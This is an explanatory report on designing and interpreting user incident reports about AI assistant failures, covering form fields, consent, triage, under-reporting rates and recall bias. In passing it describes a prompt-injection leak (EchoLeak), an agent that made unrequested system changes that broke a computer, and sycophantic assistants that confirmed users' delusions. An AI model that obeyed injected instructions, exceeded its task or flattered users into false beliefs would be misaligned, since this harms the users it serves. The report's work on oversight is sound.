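| Request | What did you ask the assistant to do? Copy your words if you can. |
| Action | What did the assistant say or do? |
| Expectation | What had you expected it to do? |
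| Consequence | What happened as a result, if anything, and to whom? |
| Reversal | Could anyone undo the effects? What did that take? |
| Discovery | How and when did you find out? |
| Model and settings | Which assistant and version did you use, and through which app or website? Which files, accounts, memories or tools could it use? |
| Transcript | Can you attach the conversation or the agent's log? |

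Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts, including developers and security researchers. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that tracks attacks on AI systems. People who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, while people who file them wanted a short form. As a compromise, the team built FLARE-AI, a reporting system with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Some questions appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. Security researchers warned that a long form would put people off, which is plausible, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports.

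The model form could likewise require only the action, the consequence and the assistant's name, and accept "I don't know" for every other question.

The question about model and settings is long because a model's name alone does not identify the system the person was using. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version and the route of access, but most existing forms have a field only for the model. People use Claude, for example, through its own website, a programming interface and other companies' products. The experts also suggested recording the expected behaviour beside the observed behaviour. Without the expected behaviour, a reader may not be able to tell why a polite and fluent answer was a failure.

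Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, provide a framework for finding causes, which explains why the details of the setting matter. They divide causes into three kinds:

- System factors are choices in how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available on that occasion.
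- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as people do.

One incident can involve all three. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot's software failed to filter the instructions (a system factor), the email was in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor), and Copilot followed the attacker's commands (a cognitive error). Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken those commands for the user's or had recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the agent's logs and reasoning traces to find out, though these traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

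The form therefore asks users for evidence that an investigator can use to test possible causes, not for the causes themselves. For instance, a shop's support agent may give vague advice because a request limit stopped it from looking up the customer's order. The customer sees only the vague advice, but can report that the agent was supposed to have access to the order. The date also helps investigators test possible causes. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator would need a report's date to match it to that change.

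A transcript copied from the screen is also incomplete, since it normally leaves out the standing instructions and much of what passed between the model and its tools. Developers have fuller logs but keep them only for a short time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. A collector should therefore ask for the conversation's identifier. As soon as a serious report arrives, the collector should also ask the developer to preserve the logs, with the reporter's permission.

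The report asks whether the damage could be undone and how the error was discovered because the later analysis needs both answers. Deleting a file does less harm if the user can restore it in a minute than if nobody can recover it, although the assistant did the same thing in both cases. Knowing how an error was discovered helps analysts see what stopped the damage. If pharmacists catch most of the dosing errors in a collection, similar errors may go unreported among people who manage their medicines without a pharmacist's help.

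### Neutral wording

A leading question can create the pattern that researchers later find in the answers.

| Leading | Neutral |
|---|---|
| Tell us about a time an AI lied to you. | Describe a time when an AI assistant made a clear difference, good or bad, to something you were doing. |
| Did the assistant ignore your instructions? | What did you ask it to do, and what did it do? |
| How badly did it harm you? | What happened as a result, if anything? |
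| Why didn't you check the answer? | How did you find out? |

If researchers ask when the assistant "lied", they assume an intention, rule out successes and reveal which category they have in mind. Asking "Why didn't you check?" blames the user, who may then leave out the most useful part of the story. Researchers can ask each person for one good incident and one bad one, and ask half of them for the good one first so that the order does not affect the results.

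Researchers must choose whether to ask for the most recent incident or the most serious one. Asking for the most recent gives a better picture of ordinary problems, because respondents cannot pick their most dramatic story. Asking for the most serious helps find rare failures, as long as nobody treats the answers as typical.

Examples help people recognise events they would not have recalled, but they also suggest answers. Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe an incident in their own words before showing them any scenarios. Asking in this order lets researchers keep the prompted and unprompted answers apart.

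### Consent, third parties and distress

A collector should ask separately for permission to analyse a report, quote it, pass it to the developer and contact the reporter again, because someone who agrees to send a report may not agree to all of these. Only 3 of the 12 schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity protects someone who is reporting on an employer's system, but it prevents follow-up questions. As a compromise, FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

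Transcripts often contain other people's private information. The daughter in the medicine case can consent for herself, but not for her mother, whose discharge letter is in the conversation. Before analysts see the file, someone should replace names, addresses and record numbers with descriptions such as "reporter's mother", but keep the drug and the dose because they are the evidence.

Collectors should accept pasted text or an uploaded file rather than ask for a public link. In 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had made shareable became easy to find through search engines. Fortune (2025) reported that some of those users may have meant only to send a chat to a friend. OpenAI withdrew the feature.

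Some evidence is illegal to hold. If an assistant has produced sexual images of children, both the reporter who uploads them and the researcher who receives them may commit an offence. Of the 12 schemes, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI begins with a question about such material and, if the report involves any, blocks the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

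For reporters who may be in distress, the form should give contact details for crisis services at the top, where they will see them before describing the event. They should be able to skip questions, stop and return later, or ask a relative to finish. They should not have to reread months of painful conversation to find an excerpt. If a reporter still believes what the assistant told them, the interviewer should record the account without endorsing or disputing the belief.

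### Duplicates and invented reports

An event counts as one incident no matter how many people report it, but if the same failure happens to different people, each case counts separately. If the daughter and the pharmacist both report the doubled tablets, the collector should link their accounts and keep both, since each may include details the other lacks.

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and suggested software that detects similar meaning as well as identical text. Such software can find possible duplicates, but a person should decide whether to merge them. If Fitts and Jones had merged similar accounts automatically, they might have counted reports from thirty-six pilots who misread an altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet as a single report.

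People who dislike a company or hope for compensation can coordinate to submit many similar reports. Warning signs include repeated phrases, a lack of checkable details and a burst of submissions within a few hours, though a real failure after an update can also cause a burst. Screenshots are easy to forge, so the best check is to compare the account with a transcript or, if the reporter agrees, with the developer's logs.

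Checking every report may cost too much. Dai and colleagues mention verifying a subset, which works best if researchers choose it at random. If records contradict 10 of 100 randomly chosen reports, the share contradicted in the whole collection probably lies between 5 and 18 percent. Researchers should count the reports they could not check as a separate group, because a missing transcript does not make an account false. If they pay participants, they should pay for time, and not pay more for reports of worse failures.

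### Urgent cases and the people who read them

A question about urgency is useful only if somebody reads the answer quickly. A research team that cannot do so should say on the form that nobody monitors the reports for emergencies.

OpenAI received warnings from users, but they did not reach anyone who was looking for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article carried by the MIT Media Lab and Khaleej Times, reports that in March 2025 the company's executives were receiving emails from users about strange and revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. According to the article, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. The emails were in effect an unplanned open call for reports, with no inclusion rule and no one assigned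 to look for a pattern.

Even a team with the right assignment can be too small to carry it out. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content.

When reports arrive faster than a team can read them, delays grow steadily. If 1,200 reports arrive each day and the team can read 1,000, a backlog of 6,000 builds up in 30 days. A new report will then wait six days if the team reads them in order. Reading urgent reports first shortens the delay for those cases, if reporters or software can identify them, but it doesn't reduce the backlog. To reduce the backlog, the team has to hire more readers, limit the number of reports it accepts, or read only a random sample of the less serious ones.

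Besides having enough people to read reports, a collector should decide in advance what justifies breaking confidentiality, who makes the decision and how fast, and should tell people this before they write a report. Eight people were killed in a Canadian school shooting on 10 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that employees had seen the suspect's conversations months earlier and discussed what to do. The company's rule required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before a referral to police, and OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the article. It is impossible to know whether an earlier call would have prevented the shooting.

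OpenAI plans to encrypt conversations so that even its own staff cannot read them, and to detect safety problems automatically. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to life, might then reach a small team of human reviewers. If the software does not flag a failure, a user's report could become the only way for anyone at the company to learn of it.

### A completed report

Ezell and colleagues cite an incident that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described in a public post in 2024. He had asked an agent to connect to another of his computers using SSH, a standard way of logging in to one machine from another. The form below uses the details from Ezell and colleagues. Any field those details don't fill contains the question a researcher should ask Shlegeris.

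| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Urgency | No sign of danger to anyone. Has the agent stopped running? |
| Reporter | The user |
| Date | 2024. On what day and at what time did the session begin? |
| Goal | To reach his desktop computer, whose address on the local network he did not know |
| Request | To log in, under the username "buck", to the computer on his network that accepted SSH connections |
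| Action | The agent made changes to the computer's system that he had not intended. Which commands did it run, and in what order? |
| Expectation | A connection to the desktop and nothing more, judging by the request. Is that right? |
| Consequence | The computer became unusable |
| Reversal | Did he repair it? How long did that take, and did he lose any files? |
| Discovery | He had walked away and forgotten that the agent was running. What did he see when he came back? |
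| Model and settings | Claude, inside a program that let it run commands and see their output. Which version was it, what standing instructions did it have, and did any command need his approval? |
| Transcript | Can he supply the agent's full log and the desktop's own system records? |

The researcher should ask for the log first. Shlegeris, for example, had walked away from the agent, so he could not describe from memory what it did next.

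## What users notice and what they report

Shlegeris could report his agent's mistake because his computer stopped working. Many failures give the user no such sign, and people who do notice a failure often tell nobody. Researchers have measured how often users miss failures and how often they leave them unreported, mostly with ordinary software. Under good conditions, trained users reported about nine in ten of the incidents that mattered. In everyday use of AI assistants, the share is probably far lower, and for some serious failures it may be close to zero.

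### How much trained users report

The most useful figures come from a trial in Castillo's 1997 thesis, which Castillo and Hartson later described at length. Twenty-four students, none majoring in computer science, each did the same six searches on the Internet Movie Database. All had practised reporting beforehand, and half had also watched a training video. They worked alone in a quiet room while a recorder captured their screens. The experimenters then watched the 24 one-hour tapes twice and noted every critical incident they saw.

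The experimenters found 97 problems on the tapes. The students had reported 66 of these, or 68 percent. The students also sent eight reports of minor problems that the experimenters could not see on the tapes, so even two careful viewings did not produce a complete list.

Castillo and Hartson break the results down by the experimenters' severity ratings:

| Severity | Incidents on the tapes | Reported by students |
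|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| Medium | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Low | 45 | 15 (33%) |
| Total | 97 | 55 |

On these figures, students reported 40 of the 52 medium- and high-severity incidents, or 77 percent. But the last column adds up to 55, not 66. Castillo and Hartson also say that 26 of the 31 missed incidents were of low severity. That leaves five missed incidents of medium or high severity, so students reported 47 of the 52, or 90 percent.

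The 11 missing reports probably explain the difference. Students rated the severity of their own incidents, and their ratings matched the experimenters' in 55 of the 66 reports. The breakdown seems to count only those 55 and treat the other 11 as unreported. If students missed 26 of the 45 low-severity incidents, they reported 19, four more than the table shows. They would also have reported seven more of the important incidents than the table shows, which accounts for all 11. Castillo and Hartson do not comment on the discrepancy, so this is an inference, but 90 percent is more likely to be right than 77 percent.

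Reporting took the students an average of 5.4 minutes, while the experimenters had expected three. The instructions were to report each incident immediately, but the students sent 52 of their 74 reports after finishing the task. The average delay ranged from 24 seconds for minor incidents to four and a half minutes for severe ones. Most students said that reporting did not interfere with their work, but they were volunteers with nothing else to do. Someone whose AI assistant has just made a serious mistake may not have five minutes to report it.

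A rate of 90 percent is close to a best case, because the students had just learned what an incident was and knew that somebody wanted to hear about it. Their tasks also had definite goals, so a student who couldn't find a list of films usually knew they had failed.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Where users report from may have little effect on what they report. Thompson (1999), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique*, compared trained users who reported remotely with others who reported in a laboratory. The users submitted 365 reports describing 117 different usability problems and 50 successes. The groups differed on only one measure: laboratory users reported more successes with a voice interface.

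Thompson also had usability experts watch users and report what they saw. The experts' results did not correlate with one another, so Thompson had to analyse each expert's results separately. This disagreement is a reason for caution about every detection rate in this field, because each rate depends on an expert's list of what went wrong. Another expert might have found more or fewer incidents on Castillo and Hartson's tapes, which would have changed their rate.

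Users also reported problems less often as Thompson's study went on. They may have learned to avoid the problems or grown tired of reporting them. A developer faces the same uncertainty when complaints about an assistant decline after a month.

A Danish experiment had much lower yields. In *Discount User Based Usability Testing*, Bruun, Gull and Hofmeister (2007) gave forty people tasks in Mozilla Thunderbird, an email program none of them had used. Ten worked in a laboratory and thought aloud. The other thirty worked at home, in three groups of ten that each reported problems in a different way.

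| Method | Problems found, of 62 | Critical problems found, of 21 | Staff hours | Problems per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 46 | 20 | 55 | 0.8 |
| Online incident form | 13 | About half | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Discussion forum | 15 | About half | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Diary | 29 | About half | 14.5 | 2.0 |

The online form, the method closest to Castillo's, found 21 percent of all the problems. This figure and the students' 68 percent measure different things. Castillo and Hartson compared each student's reports with a tape of the same student, while Bruun and colleagues compared reports from ten people at home with a list that came largely from ten other people in a laboratory. Some of the problems missing from the home reports may never have happened to anyone at home.

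The conference paper *Let Your Users Do the Testing* (2009) reports that the remote methods found about half as many problems as the laboratory did. The 2007 figures support this for critical problems but not for all problems combined, of which the form found 13 and the laboratory 46.

The form still found more than three times as many problems per hour of staff time. Bruun (2013) concluded in a later doctoral thesis, *Developer Driven and User Driven Usability Evaluations*, that evaluations run by users did better on validity, while those run by trained developers were very thorough. So users tend to report real problems but leave many out. For a taxonomy of AI failures, this would make it fairly safe to include a category supported by good reports, but much harder to interpret the absence of one.

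### Why people keep problems to themselves

People do not report everything they notice. In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), Akers and colleagues looked for unreported problems in Google SketchUp, a 3D modeling program. Thirty-five people spent 15 minutes drawing a bridge or a room and clicked a button whenever they had a problem. The program also logged each time they undid an action or erased something. Afterwards, the participants worked in pairs, watching short clips of all these moments and explaining what had happened.

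The three signals together detected 95 problems. Undo and erase events detected 74 of them, including 23 of the 25 that independent raters judged severe. Only the button detected the other 21, two of which were severe. These shares are not comparable with Castillo and Hartson's, because Akers and colleagues counted a problem as detected even if it came up only once, with a single participant. About a fifth of the usable clips showed no problem, and almost all of those came from erase events, since people also erase construction lines they no longer need.

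When a clip showed something that the participant had not reported, the researchers asked why. They obtained 52 explanations:

- In 30 cases, the participant had blamed themselves and not the software.
- In 16, the problem had seemed too minor.
- In 6, the participant had meant to report it but forgot.

The researchers had tried hard to prevent self-blame. After an early pilot, they renamed incidents "interface issues" and stressed that they were testing the software, not the people. Self-blame still accounted for more than half of the explanations. Akers and colleagues add that people are poor at explaining their own thinking, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

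Self-blame may be an even bigger obstacle with AI assistants, although this is an extrapolation. Users who get a bad answer can always blame the wording of their question, and advice about writing better prompts encourages them to. The daughter in the invented medicine case might decide that she should have typed out the letter instead of uploading a photograph. A report form can help by telling people to include failures they think were partly their own fault.

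Assistants also have rough equivalents of the undo command. Users rephrase a question, ask for another answer or restore an earlier version of a file. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined one such signal, the sentiment in software developers' messages to a coding assistant called Cider Chat. Over nine weeks, 372 users held about 6,300 conversations. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 (2 percent). The sentiment method could assess about 67 percent of the conversations, because it needed only a second message from the user.

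Signals such as undone actions and an annoyed tone can reveal failures that users noticed but did not report. Users don't react this way to failures they never noticed, so these signals miss them.

### Failures that draw no reaction

Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible when the user does not react to it. They estimate that 79 percent of failures are invisible, based on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. WildChat's users received free access in return for letting researchers release their chats without identifying details. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof used only English conversations and left out those that WildChat had marked as adversarial or explicit.

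Language models did the labelling in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation for signals such as a factual error by the assistant or an expression of frustration by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short summary of those tags, without the conversation itself, to classify whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. It marked 62,557 conversations as failures. Users reacted in 12 percent of these, reacted to one problem but missed another in a further 9 percent, and did not react in the remaining 79 percent.

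The reliability of this figure depends partly on the labels. Potts and Sudhof tested them by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders after allowing for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.84 when both read the summaries and 0.62 when both read the conversations. Models that read the same summary have less to disagree about, and they can also agree on a wrong label.

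The tags behind the summaries are even less reliable. The models' labels agreed fairly well on whether a user had corrected the assistant (0.70), but less well on whether the assistant had made a factual error (0.49) or shown false confidence (0.46). The count of complaints is therefore more reliable than the count of failures. The failure rate of 63 percent also suggests that the labels include many small disappointments that users would not think to report.

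The share of invisible failures also depends on conversation length. In 63 percent of the sample, the user sent only one message, so the log contains no reaction to the reply. Among conversations with more than one user message, invisible failures fell to 50 percent of the total.

Users who don't report a failure may still have noticed it. The most common pattern among the failures was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves without complaining or getting a resolution. Some of these users must have seen that the answer was useless and looked elsewhere, but others may have been content. Satisfied people also often just end the conversation, which is why *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 percent of user messages.

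Researchers have to ask users what they noticed to separate noticing from reacting. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) had people chat with an assistant and write down, for each response, what satisfied or dissatisfied them and why. This can capture irritation that people don't express in the chat. But it probably also makes them read more critically than usual, and it can't capture errors they believe.

The last difficulty is the age of the chats. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop in the failure rate is informative, but the invisibility of the remaining failures means much less, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. What people notice when they use current models is still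 unknown.

For these reasons, 21 percent is a rough estimate of the share of failures that users notice. It is probably below the WildChat average, because it leaves out users who noticed a failure but said nothing.

### Failures that users approve of

Users give some failures a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which the assistant could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgments on their behalf, or taking over their personal decisions. Claude models classified 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the labels fell within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale.

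Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant told users who suspected they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because researchers can seldom tell from a log what the user went on to believe or do. In 0.048 percent of conversations, about one in 2,100, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

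They then took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| User had adopted a distorted belief | Above average |
| User had acted on the assistant's guidance against their own values | Well below average |

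The second row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on user reports. Some users in this group had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a false belief, and most of the group still held the belief when the conversation ended. Those users saw no failure to report, and if they reported the conversation at all, it would perhaps be as a success.

The third row is less reassuring than it seems, because the classifier recognised these cases partly from users' expressions of regret, for example about sending a message that the assistant had drafted. Users who express regret will tend to give a low rating. A user who sent the message, lost a friend and never returned to the chat would not be in the group. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual harm as lower bounds.

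The ratings have other limits. Each one applies to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. The results show that a developer who waits for a thumbs-down will miss many of these conversations, and that reports of successful incidents need the same scrutiny as reports of failures. They do not prove that users prefer to be misled.

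### From failures to reports

The two losses multiply:

reports = occurrences × share noticed × share of noticed failures reported

The last two terms together make up r in the earlier formula for a report button. Suppose a failure happens 100 times, users notice 21 percent of the cases, and they report 5 percent of those they notice. The expected number of reports is 100 × 0.21 × 0.05, or about one, and there is a 35 percent chance of receiving none.

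The 5 percent reporting rate is an assumption, and the 21 percent is an average over very different failures. The table keeps the reporting rate at 5 percent and shows how much the result depends on the share of failures that users notice.

| Share noticed | Where the figure comes from | Expected reports from 100 cases | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Important incidents in Castillo and Hartson's trial | 4.5 | 1% |
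| 50% | Longer WildChat conversations | 2.5 | 8% |
| 21% | All WildChat failures | 1 | 35% |
| 2% | Invented, for a failure that pleases the user | 0.1 | 90% |

An average also hides a bias in the mix of reports. For example, an assistant might destroy files 50 times and feed a delusion 50 times. If users notice 90 percent of the lost files and report 10 percent of those, that gives 4.5 reports. If they notice 2 percent of the times it feeds a delusion and report 5 percent of those, that gives 0.05. The two failures are equally common, but the collection would contain about 90 reports of lost files for every report of a delusion.

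A researcher also cannot safely estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. If one report arrives, dividing by 0.0105 gives an estimate of about 95 cases. Because of chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 2 to 530, even if both shares are exactly right. They will not be, and an error in either share will also make the estimate wrong.

### Is 5 percent realistic?

Medicine has studied under-reporting for much longer than the AI industry has. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug side effects, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not. The middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 percent.

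So 5 percent is at least the right order of magnitude for the reporting rate. Serious drug reactions were not reliably reported more often than others. In general-practice studies, about 5 percent of all reactions were reported, and about 20 percent of the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the rate was about 5 percent even for serious reactions. In studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, it was about 15 percent.

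Reporting rates for particular severe drug reactions vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. One Australian centre reported 71.6 percent of its severe skin reactions, and another study found a reporting rate of 47.5 percent for severe allergic reactions. A recent German analysis, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown. No single factor can correct for under-reporting of drug reactions, and there is no reason to expect one for AI assistant failures.

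Multiplying 21 percent by Hazell and Shakir's 6 percent, a figure from medicine, also risks counting unnoticed cases twice. Their figure is a share of all the reactions that researchers found, including those that the patient or doctor may have missed, so it already covers both noticing and reporting. If the same rate held for AI failures, 100 cases would produce about six reports rather than one.

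Drug reporting, however, has advantages that AI assistants lack. Doctors can recognise many side effects, and official systems exist to receive their reports. Patients are a closer parallel to users, and they often don't know that they can report. *Comparison of patient-reported adverse drug reactions with pharmacovigilance records in gastrointestinal disorders* reports a survey of 265 adults under treatment for digestive disorders. In it, 51.7 percent said they had experienced a side effect, but only 25.7 percent knew how to report one. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* describes interviews with 15 Canadians, who were unsure whether the drug had caused their symptoms and heard nothing back after reporting.

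There is little direct evidence on assistants, but it limits the share of failures that users could have flagged through ratings. Cider Chat's users rated 2 percent of conversations. If 10 percent of those conversations contained a failure, users rated at most a fifth of the conversations with failures, even if every rating was a complaint. If 40 percent contained one, they rated at most 5 percent. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes an AI research tool whose users rated fewer than 2 percent of the reports it wrote. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also takes only a second, whereas Castillo and Hartson's students needed more than five minutes to describe an incident.

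It is therefore sensible to plan for users filing detailed reports on anywhere from well under 1 percent of failures to perhaps 20 percent of the serious ones they recognise. Anyone who publishes an estimate of total cases should calculate it for several reporting rates in that range.

### Which serious failures users catch

Castillo and Hartson's students reported medium- and high-severity incidents far more often than minor ones. A severe incident in that trial was one that got in the way of the student's task, so it was hard to miss almost by definition. Eleven students reported high-severity problems on tasks they never finished. Users of an AI assistant may not notice the most serious failures as reliably, because the worst harm can follow from a task that appears to have gone perfectly.

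| Failure | What the user sees | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a folder | The files are gone | The user, when they next need them |
| Assistant refuses or ignores a command | No result, or the wrong one | The user, at once |
| Assistant drafts a message that damages a friendship | The friend's reaction | The user, after the conversation |
| Medicine schedule doubles the dose | A neat and plausible schedule | A pharmacist, if anyone |
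| Assistant confirms a delusion | Agreement and encouragement | Relatives or friends |
| Program contains a security flaw | A program that works | An expert or an attacker |

Users are good at noticing failures in the first two rows, because lost data and refused commands break the task in ways they can see without special knowledge. The WildChat results are consistent with this. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because a programmer can run the code and see it crash. Programmers lose that advantage when the code runs but does something unsafe.

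Plausible errors are harder for users to notice, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer. Potts and Sudhof call one common pattern the confidence trap, in which the assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. They found it mainly in conversations about facts. Users may discover the error later, when a pharmacist objects or a court rejects an invented citation, but by then they may not connect it with the assistant or remember what it said.

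Flattery is the hardest failure for users to notice, because they first have to change their minds about themselves. Brooks did so with the help of another chatbot. Friends and family supplied many of the accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection, so appealing to them will probably find more such failures than any improvement to the product's report button.

Collectors can directly measure the share of failures that users notice by borrowing Castillo and Hartson's design. They would give volunteers ordinary tasks with an assistant that makes known, harmless mistakes of several kinds, then count how many people noticed each kind and how many reported it without prompting. If 20 of 100 volunteers noticed a wrong date in a fluent summary, the true share for people like them would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent. The collectors would need to tell volunteers afterwards which answers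 were wrong. The measured rates would be higher than in daily life, because people in a study pay attention, but they would show which categories a collection of user reports is most likely to miss.

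## Memory errors in incident reports and how to limit them

People who notice and report a failure may still describe it wrongly. Recall bias systematically distorts which events people remember, and how and when they remember them happening. Flanagan still accepted accounts from memory. *Application of the critical incident technique* restates his reasoning that recalled incidents are good enough for a first approximation if researchers take suitable precautions. Because most conversations with AI assistants leave a written log, researchers can often check reports against it, a precaution that Flanagan could not take.

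The experiments on recall mostly concern household spending, staged accidents and ordinary software, so they apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

### Forgetting

Flanagan's 1954 paper compares foremen who recorded incidents daily, weekly or fortnightly. The counts usually quoted are 315, 155 and 63, but these need checking against the original. If they are right, the weekly group recorded about half as many incidents as the daily group, and the fortnightly group about a fifth as many. Forgetting may not explain the whole difference, because a foreman who has to write something every evening probably also watches more closely during the day and records smaller incidents.

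Neter and Waksberg (1964) reported a US Bureau of the Census experiment on household repairs and alterations. When interviewers asked about three months instead of one, people reported substantially fewer small jobs for the same period, but almost as many large ones. By analogy, a user asked in June about the spring will probably remember that an agent deleted a folder, but not that it misnumbered some footnotes.

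### Misdating

Telescoping is remembering an event as more recent or more distant than it was. Neter and Waksberg found that, on balance, people placed earlier spending in the period the interviewer asked about. Bounded recall limits this error. An interviewer visits once to mark the start of the period, then returns and asks only about what has happened since.

*Telescoping error in recalled food consumption* (2022) describes a randomised test in Addis Ababa in which some households had two visits and others had a single visit with nothing to mark the start of the recall period. The single-visit households reported food consumption worth 16 percent more (95 percent confidence interval 7.4 to 25.9 percent). Most of the excess came from protein-rich foods that people ate less often, so the single-visit diets probably looked more varied than they were. A survey of AI failures in "the past month"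 could likewise exaggerate the variety of failures users met in that month.

Suppose that failures happen at a steady rate and that users remember each one as more recent than it was, at a fraction k of its true age. When asked about the last T days, they then report failures from the last T/k days. If k is 0.8, a question about 30 days covers 37.5 days and produces 25 percent too many reports. If users also forget 20 percent of the failures, the total is correct, but the reports still omit some of the month's failures and include others from the month before.

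Misdating can also lead an investigator to the wrong version of an assistant. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was fully deployed for only a few days in late April 2025. Suppose a user says in mid-May that ChatGPT praised a dangerous plan "last week", but the conversation took place on 26 April. An investigator who trusts the date will test a version that came after the faulty one.

### Hindsight

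Once people know how an event ended, the ending can seem to have been obvious all along. Dekker warns in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that accident investigators, looking back from outside, see events that seem to lead inevitably to the outcome, and they point out where people went wrong. Dekker argues that pointing out these errors explains little and may not help prevent another accident.

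Users can misremember what an assistant said once they know how things turned out. For example, an assistant might call a business plan promising and list four risks. The owner may later remember being told to go ahead if the business fails, or remember sound advice about risk if it succeeds. The same conversation could then enter the collection as either a failure or a success.

### Vivid and recent events

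A person asked for "a time the assistant failed" will tend to report whatever comes to mind first. Someone whose agent wiped a folder in January and has miscopied figures every week since will probably describe the lost folder. *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* raises the related concern that users who give ratings from memory may have very different tasks in mind, and that their ratings may be more exaggerated than ones given at the time.

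Unpleasant feelings usually fade faster than pleasant ones, so memory can also lead a user to describe an old failure more mildly than they would have on the day it happened.

Epidemiologists worry most about recall that differs between groups. A person who has recovered from a delusional episode has good reason to search months of chats for every flattering reply. Another user may have received the same flattery, been unharmed and forgotten it. A researcher who compared their memories would overestimate the link between flattery and harm.

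### Stories already in the news

People may also describe their experience in a way that matches a news story they have read. After reading about chatbots that encourage delusions, a user might describe an ordinary wrong answer as an attempt at manipulation. Psychologists have found that leading questions can alter what witnesses report, and a news story could plausibly have a similar effect.

But discussing an event does not always change what people report. In an experiment on workplace accidents, 196 people watched a video of a simulated accident. Some then discussed it with other witnesses, some thought about it alone and others did an unrelated task. The three groups' reports did not differ significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because the witnesses who discussed the accident had all seen the same event, whereas a newspaper story describes something that happened to somebody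 else.

A surge of reports after a news story may also be genuine, since the story may help readers recognise a failure they had not understood. Interviewers should therefore take the full account first, then ask whether the person had heard of a similar case and when. Dated reports filed before the coverage are the best comparison.

### Detail as a sign of accuracy

The workplace experiment directly challenges Flanagan's practice of trusting full and precise accounts. Some witnesses filled in a standard investigation form, and others used a form designed on psychological principles to help them remember. The second group recalled a significantly greater amount of accurate information, but a smaller share of what they wrote was correct.

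A report can contain more correct details than another and still be less accurate. In a hypothetical case, one witness gives 20 details and gets 18 right, an accuracy of 90 percent. Another gives 30 and gets 25 right, an accuracy of 83 percent. The second report has seven more correct details but five errors instead of two.

Research on flashbulb memories, the vivid memories people keep of shocking events, shows that people can remain highly confident in them after losing or changing the details. Vague reports still deserve follow-up questions, but a coder should not prefer one report to another because it is longer or more precise, especially if the reporters used different forms. Agreement with a log, a receipt or a pharmacist's note is much better evidence of accuracy than length or precision.

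### Why serious failures are remembered better and described worse

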